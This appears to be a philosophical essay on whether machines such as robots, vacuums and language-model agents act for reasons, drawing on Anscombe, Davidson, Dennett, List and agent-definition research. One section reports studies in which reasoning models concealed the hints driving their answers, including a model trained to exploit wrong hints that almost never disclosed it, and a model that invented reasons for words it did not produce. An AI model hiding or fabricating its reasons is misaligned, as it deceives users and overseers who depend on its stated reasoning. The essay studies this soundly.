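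This reply does not work for a case from John Schwenkler. A man is pumping water into one of several cisterns. He knows that some are broken but not which ones, and his happens to be sound. He has full control of what he is doing and fills the cistern intentionally, but he could say at most that he thinks he is filling it. Many philosophers have therefore adopted weaker claims, such as that people normally know what they are doing. Davidson himself held that an agent must know what she is doing under at least one description under which it is intentional. The person making copies, for example, knows that she is writing.

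So we cannot exclude a robot merely because its account of its own behaviour is sometimes wrong. Davidson's weaker condition would be met if the humanoid knew it was reaching for something, even if it was mistaken about what.

### The cat and the warehouse arm

Anscombe ties intention to the question "Why?", but she does not restrict it to creatures that can answer. She thinks we are right to ascribe intentions to animals. If a cat crouches and slinks along with its eyes on a bird, and someone asks why it is moving like that, we say that it is stalking the bird. This describes an intention because it goes beyond the cat's bare movements and because the cat perceives the bird, as we can see from where it looks and what it does if it catches the bird. The cat cannot state its intention, and Anscombe refuses to count the stalking as an expression of it, since we might as well say that a car's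 stalling expresses its being about to stop.

Her position is thus more generous than the standard picture that Wong describes, and it might seem to include the warehouse arm. The arm closes its gripper in order to lift a box, and lifts the box in order to load the belt. Its cameras register the box, and its movements change when the box moves. But Anscombe warns that any event with effects can be given wider descriptions, so the case for the arm, like the case for the cat, depends largely on perception. She does not say what perceiving requires, and she does not offer her remarks as a test for doubtful cases. She observes that we naturally talk about cats in this way, but we talk just as naturally about a vacuum "looking for" its dock. Unless such talk is enough, which would make the account very broad, we need a theory of what a cat has and a camera lacks, and *Intention* does not contain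 one.

### A plan in words

Unlike the cat, the humanoid and the ticket buyer can produce sentences that have the form of an answer to "Why?". Gemini Robotics 1.5, for example, writes that it will move the gripper left so that it is closer to the clothes. But such a sentence could still be only a sign of what is coming, like the stall of the car, or a little speech that does not determine what the robot is doing.

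Anscombe imagines a man who directs the construction of a building he cannot see, giving orders but receiving no reports. His knowledge of the building is practical knowledge, because nothing will be built unless he settles what is to be done and in what order. The humanoid's planning model also works only by giving orders, since its sole output is text. Unlike the man, it receives camera images, which it uses to track progress. That alone does not rule out practical knowledge, because people also look at their work as they go. It would be a problem if the images were the model's only source of information about what the robot was doing, as observation is for the detective.

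Suppose the plan reads "bottom shelf" and the robot puts the watering can on the middle one. If the planner then outputs an instruction to move the can down, the plan is working like the shopping list. If it instead reports that the robot has tidied the can away onto the middle shelf, its sentences follow the behaviour, like the detective's record. Correcting the behaviour to match the plan is not enough, though, because the docking vacuum also corrects its course without knowing what it is doing. The plan would also need the order that Anscombe found in the man's answers. If the user cancelled the tidying, the robot should also drop the steps towards the shelves. If someone blocked the way, it should look for another means to the same end.

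An engineer can test all of this. The earlier robot did better with its written steps switched on, which is a small start. But a follower of Anscombe could object that a sentence might guide a movement without being anyone's understanding of that movement, as a recorded voice might guide a driver.

The ticket buyer raises a different problem, since it usually explains its actions afterwards. When someone asks why it chose the late showing, the program gives the model the question along with a log of the searches and the payment. The question already includes the fact that it chose the late showing, and the model can draw a reason from the log. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly notes that a person may know what she is doing only because we asked her why she is doing it. To find out whether the ticket buyer knows more than an outsider who reads the log, we have to interfere with what happens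 before it answers.

### What a model leaves out

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic studied two models that write out their reasoning before they answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it or an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. After correcting for switches that would have happened by chance, they found that Claude mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

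They also trained a model in six settings that rewarded following a wrong hint. It learned to follow the hint on more than 99 per cent of the questions, but in five of the settings it mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

These results show that something can determine a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. The written reasoning may still affect the answer, and it may matter much more on a harder task that the model can only solve in steps. Both models date from early 2025, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems.

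A second experiment comes closer to Anscombe's question because it concerns what a model meant to say. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025), also at Anthropic, inserted an unrelated word such as "bread" into a conversation as if Claude had said it, then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, this time adding a pattern associated with bread to the model's internal activity at a point before the inserted word. The model accepted the word as its own more often, and sometimes invented a reason for it.

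If the model had judged only by whether "bread" suited the conversation, the added pattern should have made no difference, so its answer seems to depend partly on its own earlier state. This access is unreliable, though. In a separate test, the best model noticed and named a planted concept in only about a fifth of trials. Nor could either experiment establish practical knowledge, because a model that consults its earlier states and reports them correctly is still keeping a record, as the detective would be even if he could read the shopper's mind.

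### People invent reasons too

Psychologists have found people doing much the same. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that we may have little or no direct access to the higher mental processes behind our responses. In their best-known experiment, which *Confabulation and rational obligations for self knowledge* treats as the paradigm of its kind, they laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked people which they preferred. Most chose a pair towards the right. When asked why, they praised its knit, sheerness or weave and did not mention its position. Philosophers and psychologists call this confabulation, the sincere invention of a false explanation.

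Choice blindness experiments resemble Lindsey's inserted word even more closely. A participant picks the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly hands her the photograph she rejected and asks why she chose it. Many people don't notice the swap and give reasons. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson and colleagues (2006) compared the words people used after a swap with those they used when given the face they had chosen, and found very few differences. So we can learn little about where an explanation comes from by how fluent it is, in people or in models.

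If confabulation disqualified a speaker from acting for reasons, it would disqualify most of us. Constantine Sandis, a philosopher of action, thinks the experiments do not even show that people are wrong about their reasons. In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* (2021), he distinguishes the reasons why someone acts from the reasons for which she acts. If I oversleep and miss a lecture, my oversleeping is a reason why I missed it, but I did not miss it for that reason. If I see a doctor because I constantly oversleep, the oversleeping is a consideration I act on. *Are Reasons Like Shampoo?* (2019) makes the same point with jealousy, which may explain what I do to a rival without being a consideration in favour of doing it. Sandis complains that Davidson uses "the reason why an agent did something" and "the agent's reason" interchangeably, and that later philosophers inherited the habit.

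In *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, Sandis argues that people in these experiments often correctly report the considerations they acted on but are largely unaware of why they took themselves to have those reasons. On this view, the stockings' position made one pair look finer, and the shopper chose it because it looked finer. According to a review of his book in Times Higher Education, his view is that the features as she sees them still guide her choice. The defence works less well for choice blindness, because someone who praises the smile on a face she rejected cannot have chosen that face for its smile.

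One could defend the models in Chen's study in a similar way. Perhaps the professor's hint made certain arguments more likely to appear in the written reasoning, and the model then based its answer on those arguments. The hint would be a reason why the model gave that answer, and the arguments would be its reasons for giving it. Or perhaps the model settled on the hinted answer first, and the arguments had no effect on it. Counting how often the model mentions the hint cannot distinguish these possibilities. A better test would be to alter the written arguments and see whether the answer changes.

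Sandis accepts that there are reasons why robots behave as they do, which we can find in their programming and surroundings. He asks whether they can act in the light of considerations that they take to favour what they do. The docking vacuum plainly does not. Its low voltage is a reason why it turns round, but nothing in its program treats the voltage as counting in favour of turning. The ticket buyer is a harder case. Suppose it writes that the late showing is cheaper, would have chosen the early one if the prices had been reversed, and ignores the price once the user says that money is no object. The price then influences its choice much as a consideration influences ours, and it is no longer obvious what "taking" the price to favour the late showing would add.

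Drawing on Anscombe, Zhang and Varshney argue in *Conceptualizing Agency* that we learn to give reasons among other conscious beings who can understand and challenge them. A draughtsman can explain his shading because he learned from other artists what shading does. An AI system cannot take part in such a practice, they claim, so even its convincing explanations are only "simulations of reason-giving". But they assume without argument that these systems lack consciousness, and Anscombe's own conditions concern what the agent knows. Her question does need someone to ask it, but the user of the ticket-buying program can do that, and can object that the late showing ends after the last bus. If the program then changes the booking, the user's reason has affected what the program does, whether or not the program understood it.

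Sandis also stresses shared practices, though he is concerned with how we understand machines. The University of Hertfordshire's *Improving the Design of Intelligible Artificial Intelligence at Microsoft*, an account of his work with the company, reports his criticism of attempts to build systems that describe their own programming in a human-like way. He compares this to explaining our actions by describing neural events. By his distinction, a ticket-buying system that described its own computations with perfect accuracy would explain only why it bought the ticket, without giving a reason for which it bought it.

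## Agents defined by how they interact with their surroundings

Many engineers and cognitive scientists define an agent by how it takes in information from its surroundings and how it changes them, without mentioning beliefs, desires or reasons. By that standard, even the docking vacuum may be an agent, although it has no reason for turning round.

### From percepts to actions

In the best-known definition of this sort, from Russell and Norvig's textbook, an agent is anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, such as motors, a screen or a network connection. A percept is what the sensors deliver at one moment, and a percept sequence is everything they have delivered so far. The agent function assigns an action to every possible percept sequence, and so describes the agent's behaviour completely.

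Part of this function is easy to write down for the docking vacuum. If the voltage is above the threshold, it keeps cleaning. If the voltage is below the threshold and the infrared signal comes from the left, it turns left. These entries depend only on the latest percept, but other machines need the history of percepts. A ticket-buying program that has already paid should not pay again just because it receives the same web page.

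Russell and Norvig distinguish the agent function from the program that computes it. In principle, a program could store the function as a table with a row for each percept sequence. But with only ten possible percepts at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of a hundred steps, far more than the atoms in the observable universe. Real programs therefore compute the action from rules, a memory or a trained network. A table, a programmer's rules and a trained network would all have the same agent function if they gave the same action for every percept sequence.

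In the textbook, a rational agent must also choose whatever action it can expect to score best on some performance measure, given its percepts and built-in knowledge. The designer usually picks the measure, such as the area of clean floor, so the robot's success can be judged whether or not it wants a clean floor.

### Two coupled systems

Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist who works with simulated creatures, proposed a different description in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction* (1995). He models the agent and its environment as two dynamical systems, which means that each has a state that changes over time according to a law. Slightly simplified, his equations are:

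dxₐ/dt = A(xₐ, S(xₑ))

dxₑ/dt = E(xₑ, M(xₐ))

xₐ is the state of the agent, xₑ is the state of the environment, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which these states change. A and E are the laws that govern the changes. The sensory function S gives the environment's influence on the agent, and the motor function M gives the agent's influence on the environment. Beer's full version also has a term in each equation for conditions that play no part in the coupling. Since each equation contains the other system's state, we generally cannot work out what one system will do without considering the other.

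A simple example is a robot with two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of its two wheels, in a room with a lamp. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg made vehicles of this kind famous. Schöner explains in *Embodied nervous systems* that their sensors turn a physical intensity into a level of activation, and their motors turn activation into a physical effect such as a turning rate. Here xₐ consists of two activation levels, left and right, and xₑ is the robot's position and heading relative to the lamp. S gives the brightness at each sensor, and A moves each activation level towards its sensor's reading, with a slight lag. M sets the right wheel's speed from the left activation and the left wheel's speed from the right activation. E turns the wheel speeds into a change of position and heading.

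If the lamp is ahead and to the left, the left sensor receives more light. The left activation rises, the right wheel speeds up and the robot swings left. As it turns to face the lamp, the two readings even out and the robot drives towards it. No symbol in the equations represents the aim of reaching the lamp. If an engineer connected each sensor to the wheel on its own side instead, the same parts would steer the robot away.

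Because of the lag, the robot's behavior depends on its internal state as well as its current sensor readings. If someone switches off the lamp mid-turn, the robot keeps turning until the left activation has died away. Another robot that has been in the dark for an hour has the same sensor readings but does not turn.

*The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) analyses a more elaborate case. A simulated agent moves left and right while objects fall towards it from above. Seven distance sensors feed five interconnected neurons, which drive two motor neurons. An algorithm modelled on evolution set the connection strengths, favouring agents that caught circles and avoided diamonds. The best agent averaged 97 per cent of the maximum score over 10,000 random trials. It centres itself under any object and then scans the object by moving from side to side.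 The swings shrink under a circle until the agent is in position to catch it, but the agent eventually moves well away from a diamond.

Beer argues that such behaviour arises from the interaction of nervous system, body and environment, and that we cannot properly attribute it to any one of them alone. This makes it hard to distinguish what the agent does from what happens to it. When a woman waves to a friend, the floor helps to hold her up, but we still attribute the wave to her. Beer's equations give no basis for doing so, because they have the same form for the agent and the environment. If we swapped the labels, the room would be the agent and the robot its environment. *A Minimal Active Inference Agent* (2015), which uses a similar model in discrete time steps, acknowledges that its equations describe an arbitrary coupled system and contain nothing "agentive".

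The equations also do not determine where the agent ends. In the lamp example, the robot's position and heading were part of the environment, so the agent consisted only of two activation levels. Engineers sometimes draw the boundary there deliberately. *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering* (2024) defines an agent as an entity with a body that senses and acts, but places the body outside the agent's internal "brain", in the external world. *$G$-systems and 4E Cognitive Science* (2025) describes it as ironic that a field which insists on the close connection of body and environment must struggle to separate them in its mathematics.

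Beer's 1995 paper also contains an account of adaptive fit. According to its abstract, an agent fits its environment if the coupled system satisfies a given constraint as it changes over time. For the vacuum, the constraint might be that the battery never runs flat. We can then judge when the vacuum is doing well, but somebody has to choose the constraint, and they could equally choose one on the temperature of the room. Barandiaran and colleagues later required an agent's norms to come from the agent itself. In a later essay, *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, Beer says that the mere idea of a dynamical system is too weak to be a scientific theory of anything. It is therefore more charitable to read his equations as a way of describing agents we have already picked out than as a test for finding them.

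### What the body contributes

Rolf Pfeifer, a roboticist at the University of Zurich, developed a similar approach by building machines. His work belongs to embodied cognition, a research programme that emphasises the body's importance to cognitive abilities (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Embodied Cognition*).

One of Pfeifer's favourite examples is a group of small robots that his colleagues Marinus Maris and René te Boekhorst placed among scattered foam cubes. Each robot has sensors at the front left and front right, and its program turns it away from anything the sensors detect. A cube straight ahead falls between the sensors, so the robot pushes it along without detecting it. When the robot detects a second cube on one side, it turns away and leaves the first cube beside the second. After a while, most of the cubes lie in a few heaps. The program only avoids obstacles, though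 a spectator would say that the robots are tidying up. With a sensor in the middle, the robots would avoid every cube and no heaps would form.

Pfeifer concludes that we should not mistake an observer's description of behaviour for the mechanism that produces it. He also requires what he calls a complete agent to do more than sense and move. Among other things, it must operate without human control and keep itself supplied with energy. The vacuum that docks to recharge comes closer to this than the warehouse arm, which is far more skilful but draws its power from the mains.

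### Are these definitions behaviourist?

Longin writes that dynamical systems theory, for which he cites Beer, defines systems as agents merely by how their behaviour interacts with the environment. He is in effect accusing the theory of behaviourism, a word with several meanings. Psychologists such as B. F. Skinner explained behaviour by a history of stimuli and rewards, not by mental states. Some philosophers held that having a mental state is nothing more than being disposed to behave in certain ways. Neither group was defining agency, but a corresponding view of agency holds that whether a system is an agent depends only on what outputs it would produce for any given inputs.

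Russell and Norvig's definition is behaviourist in this sense, even though their agents may have memories. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) illustrates why with a small controller that has three memory states, α, β and γ, and two actions. Action 1 keeps a hidden feature of the environment fixed, and action 0 resets it at random. When the controller observes a 1 in state β, it moves to γ and takes action 1, but when it observes a 1 in state γ, it moves to α and takes action 0. The latest observation is therefore not enough to predict the next action. But because the controller follows fixed rules, each action can be predicted from its starting state and the whole sequence of observations. The agent function therefore captures everything the controller does without including its memory states.

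The rest of Russell and Norvig's textbook is less behaviourist than its definition of an agent, because it sorts agent programs by what is inside them, from simple reflexes to models of the world, goals and measures of utility. These differences affect how well an agent copes, but a program with only simple reflexes still counts as an agent under the definition.

The charge doesn't fit Beer well, because the agent's internal state appears in both of his equations and he traces the simulated agent's behaviour down to the properties of its neurons. Two controllers with the same outputs could have quite different equations. But he avoids saying what the internal states are about. In his view, how a state affects the agent's response to later inputs matters more than any content we might assign to it. He and Davidson therefore both look inside the agent, but they disagree about whether we need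 representations to explain behaviour. A critic could more fairly complain that nothing in Beer's account makes any internal state a reason for acting.

### Three criteria at a chosen level

Floridi and Sanders (2004) set three conditions for agency in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. An agent must be interactive, meaning it responds to a stimulus by changing its state; autonomous, meaning it can also change its state without a stimulus; and adaptable, meaning it can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features, or observables, we choose to include when we describe it.

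Whether the warehouse arm counts as an agent during training depends in this way on what we record. If we record only the boxes and the arm's movements, the arm is an agent at that level. It is interactive because it moves when a box arrives, and autonomous because it tries random movements when nothing in front of it has changed. It is adaptable because, after a few thousand attempts, it responds differently to a box in the same position.

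Now suppose that we also record the rewards, the neural network's numerical settings and the training program that adjusts them. In the first description, the arm's rule changed whenever the settings did. In the new description, the settings are part of the arm's state, and a fixed rule calculates the new settings from the old ones and the latest reward. Because this rule never changes, the arm is not adaptable at this level and so is not an agent, although it is moving the same boxes in the same way.

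The same is true of anything that learns in a lawful way. If fixed physical laws govern the brain, then human beings would not count as adaptable either under a sufficiently detailed description. Floridi and Sanders accept that agenthood is relative to a level of abstraction, and for some purposes this is harmless. But it is hard to believe that a woman stops being an agent when a neuroscientist describes her in more detail. Davidson also relied on descriptions, but he avoided this result by counting an event as an action if it is intentional under at least one description. Floridi and Sanders could similarly count a system as an agent if it meets the three conditions at some level. But many devices would then qualify, since we can make them look autonomous by leaving their timers out of the description.

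Engineers often freeze the network's settings when training ends, so the arm is no longer adaptable even at the first level. Another odd result, then, is that the arm would stop being an agent once it had become good at its job.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, adopt the three criteria but deny that current AI systems have even basic agency. They say, for example, that large language models cannot adapt to new contexts. In one sense the ticket buyer can adapt, because it stops choosing by price once the user says that price doesn't matter, but the trained settings of its model have not changed. Formosa and colleagues restate the criteria without the levels of abstraction, which may explain a good part of the disagreement. They also add a requirement that an agent's goals be its own,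 as a bacterium's goal of survival supposedly is.

### Thermostats, chatbots and emissions software

The usual objection to all these definitions is that they include too much. A thermostat receives a series of temperatures and switches the heating on or off, so it has an agent function. It also forms a coupled system with the room. Longin mentions the software Volkswagen used to manipulate its cars' emissions. It used readings from the car to recognise an official test, then switched the emission controls to a cleaner setting. The software sensed and acted in pursuit of a goal, but we would normally say that people at Volkswagen cheated and used the software to do it.

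Floridi and Sanders's three criteria are more selective than this objection suggests. A plain thermostat fails autonomy and adaptability, because it changes its state only when the temperature changes and never changes its rule. The emissions software also fails adaptability. Tay comes closest to meeting all three, because its messages changed in response to what users wrote.

In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Van Lier criticizes a looser definition that Floridi and Sanders start with. It defines an agent as a system that initiates a transformation in its environment, produces an effect on it or exerts power over it. Floridi and Sanders themselves say that this definition doesn't distinguish a man called Jan from an earthquake. Van Lier objects that we already have the words "cause" and "force" for what the two have in common, so calling both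 agents explains nothing further. Her conclusion that every artificial system is an agent for Floridi follows from this first definition, but not from the three criteria.

Engineers can reply that they never meant to define action. Russell and Norvig say that the notion of an agent is a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. They point out that we could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that displays "4" after the percepts "2 + 2 =", but we would learn nothing about calculators. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke raise doubts about how much we can learn about intentional agency from embodied AI. They allow that this limitation might not matter to an engineer, though it matters to anyone modelling natural cognition.

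This is a good reply, since a thermostat is no counterexample to a definition meant only to help people design controllers. But the reply fails when someone uses the definition to show that a machine acts.

### Acting without intelligence

Floridi has since made a much bolder claim in a 2023 article about ChatGPT and similar systems. He says that we have "decoupled the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent". He thinks language models act without understanding anything, and that what is new about AI is its form of agency, which involves no intelligence. Striano's *Can artificial agents act?* discusses the article.

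If a definition of agency doesn't require intelligence, agency without intelligence is nothing new. Earthquakes have it on the loosest definition, and Striano notes that one could say the same of plants, which also behave purposefully and successfully. Floridi's claim is more interesting if we emphasise "successfully", since language models now complete tasks that previously only people who understood them could complete. But then the claim is about which tasks require understanding, and it gives us no independent reason to call completing a task an action.

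Van Lier objects that the models do not produce meaningful texts by themselves. A user needs understanding to write a suitable prompt, judge the result and ask for corrections. Borrowing an idea from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, she attributes the text to a collaborative agent made up of the user and the model, with the user in charge. Since the user is intelligent, their joint agency is not free of intelligence.

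Her objection fits the chatbots of 2023 better than the ticket-buying system, whose user types one sentence and may see nothing more until the ticket arrives. Supervision also doesn't by itself show that the supervised party isn't acting. A diner who orders a meal and sends back the soup is in charge in much the same way as a user, but the cook still makes the soup. We know that the cook is an agent and don't know whether the model is, so the comparison shows only that collaboration doesn't settle whether the model is acting.

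Van Lier prefers a narrower notion, on which an agent is something that things can be "up to". She applies it to self-driving laboratories, in which an AI system generates hypotheses, designs experiments to test them and carries them out on a robotic platform. Such a laboratory needs no researcher at any of these steps, but it works within a narrow field, with fixed equipment and often by a method that its designers chose in advance, so one could also call it a very advanced form of automation. She does not decide whether it is an agent or only automation. The definition that includes earthquakes would count the laboratory as an agent simply because it moves objects.

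## Reading beliefs and goals off behaviour

Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent leaves out beliefs and goals. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett kept them, but thought a system needed far less to have them than Davidson did. Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as if it had them and acted sensibly on them, without first finding a belief inside it. Because these predictions can fail, we can test such attributions, and several groups of AI researchers have developed ways to do this.

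### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Suppose we are playing chess against a computer and want to predict its next move. We could measure the state of its circuits and use the laws of physics to calculate what they will do. Dennett calls this the physical stance. *The Intentional Stance*, a set of Lancaster University course notes, describes the calculation as prodigious but possible in principle. We could instead take the design stance and work out from the program which move the computer will make if nothing breaks. We do much the same when we trust a clock to show five o'clock in fifteen minutes without knowing how its wheels fit together.

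The third option, the intentional stance, is to treat the computer as a player that wants to win and knows the position, and then look for its best move. Most human opponents have no other practical way to predict it, though the method fails when the computer plays badly. Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's definition of an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance".

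Dennett allows that we can take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat. As Bennett puts it in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, we would then say that the thermostat closed its switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would warm it. Bennett thinks an intentional description is justified only if it shows a unity that a mechanical description would miss. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different stimuli, and physiology alone is unlikely to reveal what these have in common. But a single mechanism accounts for everything the thermostat does, so attributing a desire to it adds nothing to the explanation.

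The docking vacuum is only a slightly better candidate for having beliefs and goals. The rule about voltage and infrared light is just as short as saying that the vacuum wants to charge and believes the dock is to its left, and it predicts more, including that the vacuum will still drive up to a dock that cannot charge it.

### Are the beliefs really there?

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that even if a system has beliefs because it is useful to describe it that way, the beliefs do not exist only in the observer's mind, since a description is useful only if it picks up a pattern in the behaviour. A pattern is real, on his view, if it lets us compress the data, which means reproducing them from something shorter than a complete list. A thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1 compress to "01, five hundred times". If a few digits are wrong, we can list the exceptions and still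 save space. We cannot compress the results of a thousand coin tosses.

Dennett illustrates the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. One arrangement of five "on" cells, called a glider, reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. If nothing gets in its way, someone who knows about gliders can predict where it will be in four hundred steps without calculating the state of every cell. Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are patterns of this sort in people's behaviour.

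Dennett also compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity isn't a piece of matter, but physicists have good reason to recognise it because it simplifies their calculations. He contrasts it with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. This point is just as well defined, but it has no scientific use.

Robert Nozick objected that a sufficiently intelligent alien could compute everything we do from physics without needing to mention beliefs. *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* recounts Dennett's answer that the alien would still be missing something real. It might calculate the path of every molecule in a woman's arm as she waves to a friend, but unless it noticed that she wanted to greet him, it would not see that a shout or a nod would have worked equally well.

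### From useful description to evidence

Dennett accepts that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, with no further fact to decide between them. List thinks this leaves too much to the interpreter. He treats the success of intentional explanation as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. Similarly, we believe in gravity because it explains so much, without supposing that gravity consists in our explanations. If we can explain a machine well only by attributing beliefs and goals to it, we have reason to think it really has them.

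The humanoid that someone next door secretly controls illustrates the difference. We could predict its tidying very well by treating it as an agent. List can say that this predictive success was good evidence of the humanoid's agency but turned out to be misleading. Dennett would have to say that we had found an intentional system but drawn its boundary too tightly, since the system also included the operator.

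In List's version, the evidence is meant to support claims about beliefs, which he defines as representations of how things are, and desires, which he defines as representations of a state to be achieved or as rankings of such states. Whether language models have beliefs in this sense is disputed. They may give inconsistent answers when the same question is worded differently, which suggests that they have no stable belief on the matter. But List cites an argument by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that a system trained only to predict text might still acquire beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. He also cites a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode positions in space and time. A unit that encodes a city's longitude shows that the network carries that information, but to show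 that the network believes anything about the city, we would also have to know how it uses the information.

### Choice and control

List's main question is whether AI systems could have free will, for which he sets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency.** The system can act in pursuit of goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** It has more than one course of action open to it.
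- **Causal control.** Its intentional states make the difference to what it does.

Only the first is required to be an agent at all, but List argues that the second comes with it. To explain why someone voted for a party, a political scientist assumes that the voter could have chosen another party, compared the options in light of her preferences and picked one. Without the assumption that she had options, the explanation would not treat her vote as a choice.

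List explains causal control with the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. His intention makes the difference if he would not have raised his arm without it, and would still have raised his arm with it in other similar circumstances. The exact state of his neurons fails the first condition, because he would probably have voted the same way if a few neurons had fired slightly differently. So the intention explains the vote better than the neural state does, even though the neurons implement the intention.

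List's control requirement partly answers Davidson's problem of the climber. The climber's hands would not have loosened if he had not wanted to be rid of the weight. But on another day he might have had the same wish and kept his grip, in which case the wish did not control the loosening in the way List requires. The problem remains for a climber who loses his nerve every time he has the wish.

The ticket-buying program might satisfy the condition. Suppose the user's wish for a cheap seat determines which showing the program books, across different cinemas and websites. We could then explain its bookings better by citing a goal than by listing the model's numerical settings. List does not think it matters that such a program waits for a request before doing anything. He compares it to a hibernating animal, whose agency is only dormant.

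### "It is only an algorithm"

A critic might accept that talk of goals is convenient but insist that the machine is only running an algorithm, which leaves nothing for goals to explain. This is a different objection from Searle's, which is that a program's symbols mean nothing to it. List replies that we can describe the same system at several levels. A woman is a biophysical system, and a surgeon may need to describe her as one, but this does not show that she never votes for a reason. Similarly, a computer is a set of circuits, a device that performs binary operations and a machine running applications, and software engineers need the last description to do their work.

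The reply shows that a true description of a machine in terms of algorithms does not rule out one in terms of goals, but it doesn't show that any particular machine has goals. A word processor can also be described at a higher level, in terms of documents and fonts, yet it has no goals. To show that a machine is an agent, List still needs his claim that beliefs and goals explain its behaviour better than anything else does.

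List also uses levels to explain how a deterministic machine could have alternatives. Suppose the ticket buyer runs on a deterministic computer and has found two equally good showings, one early and one late. Many exact states of the computer fit that description. Some lead it to book the early showing and others the late one, so the coarser description permits both outcomes even though each exact state permits only one. He argues that the coarser level is the relevant one for choice, in people as well as machines.

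By the same reasoning, a lottery drum has alternatives, since many arrangements of the balls fit the description "full and spinning". List can exclude the drum because nobody needs beliefs and goals to explain which ball comes out. But that relies on his first condition, intentional agency. His second condition, having alternatives, adds very little once we have decided that something is an intentional agent.

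List denies free will to a thermostat and a simple chess computer because we can explain both well without mentioning choice. We can describe the chess computer as a system that moves from each position to exactly one next position. But he adds that if the rule for finding the next position has to mention the computer's objective, the explanation may still involve choice. He thinks we may attribute free will to a system so complex that only intentional explanation is feasible, as we do to people.

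However, which explanations are practicable depends on our knowledge and abilities. If researchers learned to explain every step of the ticket buyer's network in simple mechanical terms, List's evidence for the program's agency would be weaker, even though the program had not changed. He can reply that losing evidence for something does not make it disappear, and that a perfect neuroscience would not abolish human agency either. That reply works only if something about the program itself, such as how it uses its representations, makes it an agent.

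### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's comparison of stances into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that connects inputs with outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues more or less well. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each hypothesis after we have watched the system for a while. If we start with equal confidence in both, the probability that the system is an agent is

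P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

A triangle on a grid can move in four directions, and it makes five moves to the right, towards a red balloon. Suppose that an agent with the goal of reaching the balloon would make each of these moves with probability 0.9, while something that moved at random would make each with probability 0.25. The probability of all five moves is then 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, if the triangle has the goal, and 0.25⁵, or about 0.00098, if it moves at random. The moves are therefore evidence for the goal, with a likelihood ratio of about 605 to 1.

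But random movement is a weak alternative hypothesis. The hypothesis that the device follows the rule "go right" 90 per cent of the time predicts the five moves exactly as well as the goal does. To separate these two hypotheses, we can move the balloon to the triangle's left. Each move to the left then has a probability of 0.9 under the goal hypothesis, but only about 0.033 under the rule, a third of the remaining 10 per cent. One such move favours the goal by 27 to 1, and two favour it by 729 to 1.

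Orseau and colleagues average over the rules a device might follow instead of choosing one in advance. In their experiments, a device responds only to its last move and to what is in the next cell, such as a wall or a balloon, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different fixed rules. Averaging over the possible rules, including unreliable ones, in effect lets the method learn the device's habits as it moves. If the triangle keeps moving right across empty cells, the first such move gets a probability of 1/4, the next 2/5, then 3/6, 4/7 and 5/8, which multiply to 1/56. The agent hypothesis also requires averaging, over four possible balloons and all degrees of competence. If one balloon is straight ahead and the other three are straight behind, the five moves have a probability of about 1/24 under this hypothesis. The odds in favour of an agent are then only about 2.4 to 1, far below 605.

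Longer paths gave much clearer results. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 in favour of the device hypothesis. When it went straight to a balloon, they were about 940 to 1 in favour of the agent hypothesis. The odds for the agent hypothesis rose to nearly 100,000 to 1 when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36. The inefficient route was better evidence of a goal because it was long and difficult, and simple reactions did not explain it well.

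A path that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another seemed to come from a device until the researchers allowed agents to change goals. The method gave a 92 per cent probability that a triangle moving at random for 100 steps was a device, although the device hypothesis explained its movement hardly any better than the agent hypothesis did. Because the method has no third category for systems that are neither, its probabilities compare the two descriptions without measuring how good either is.

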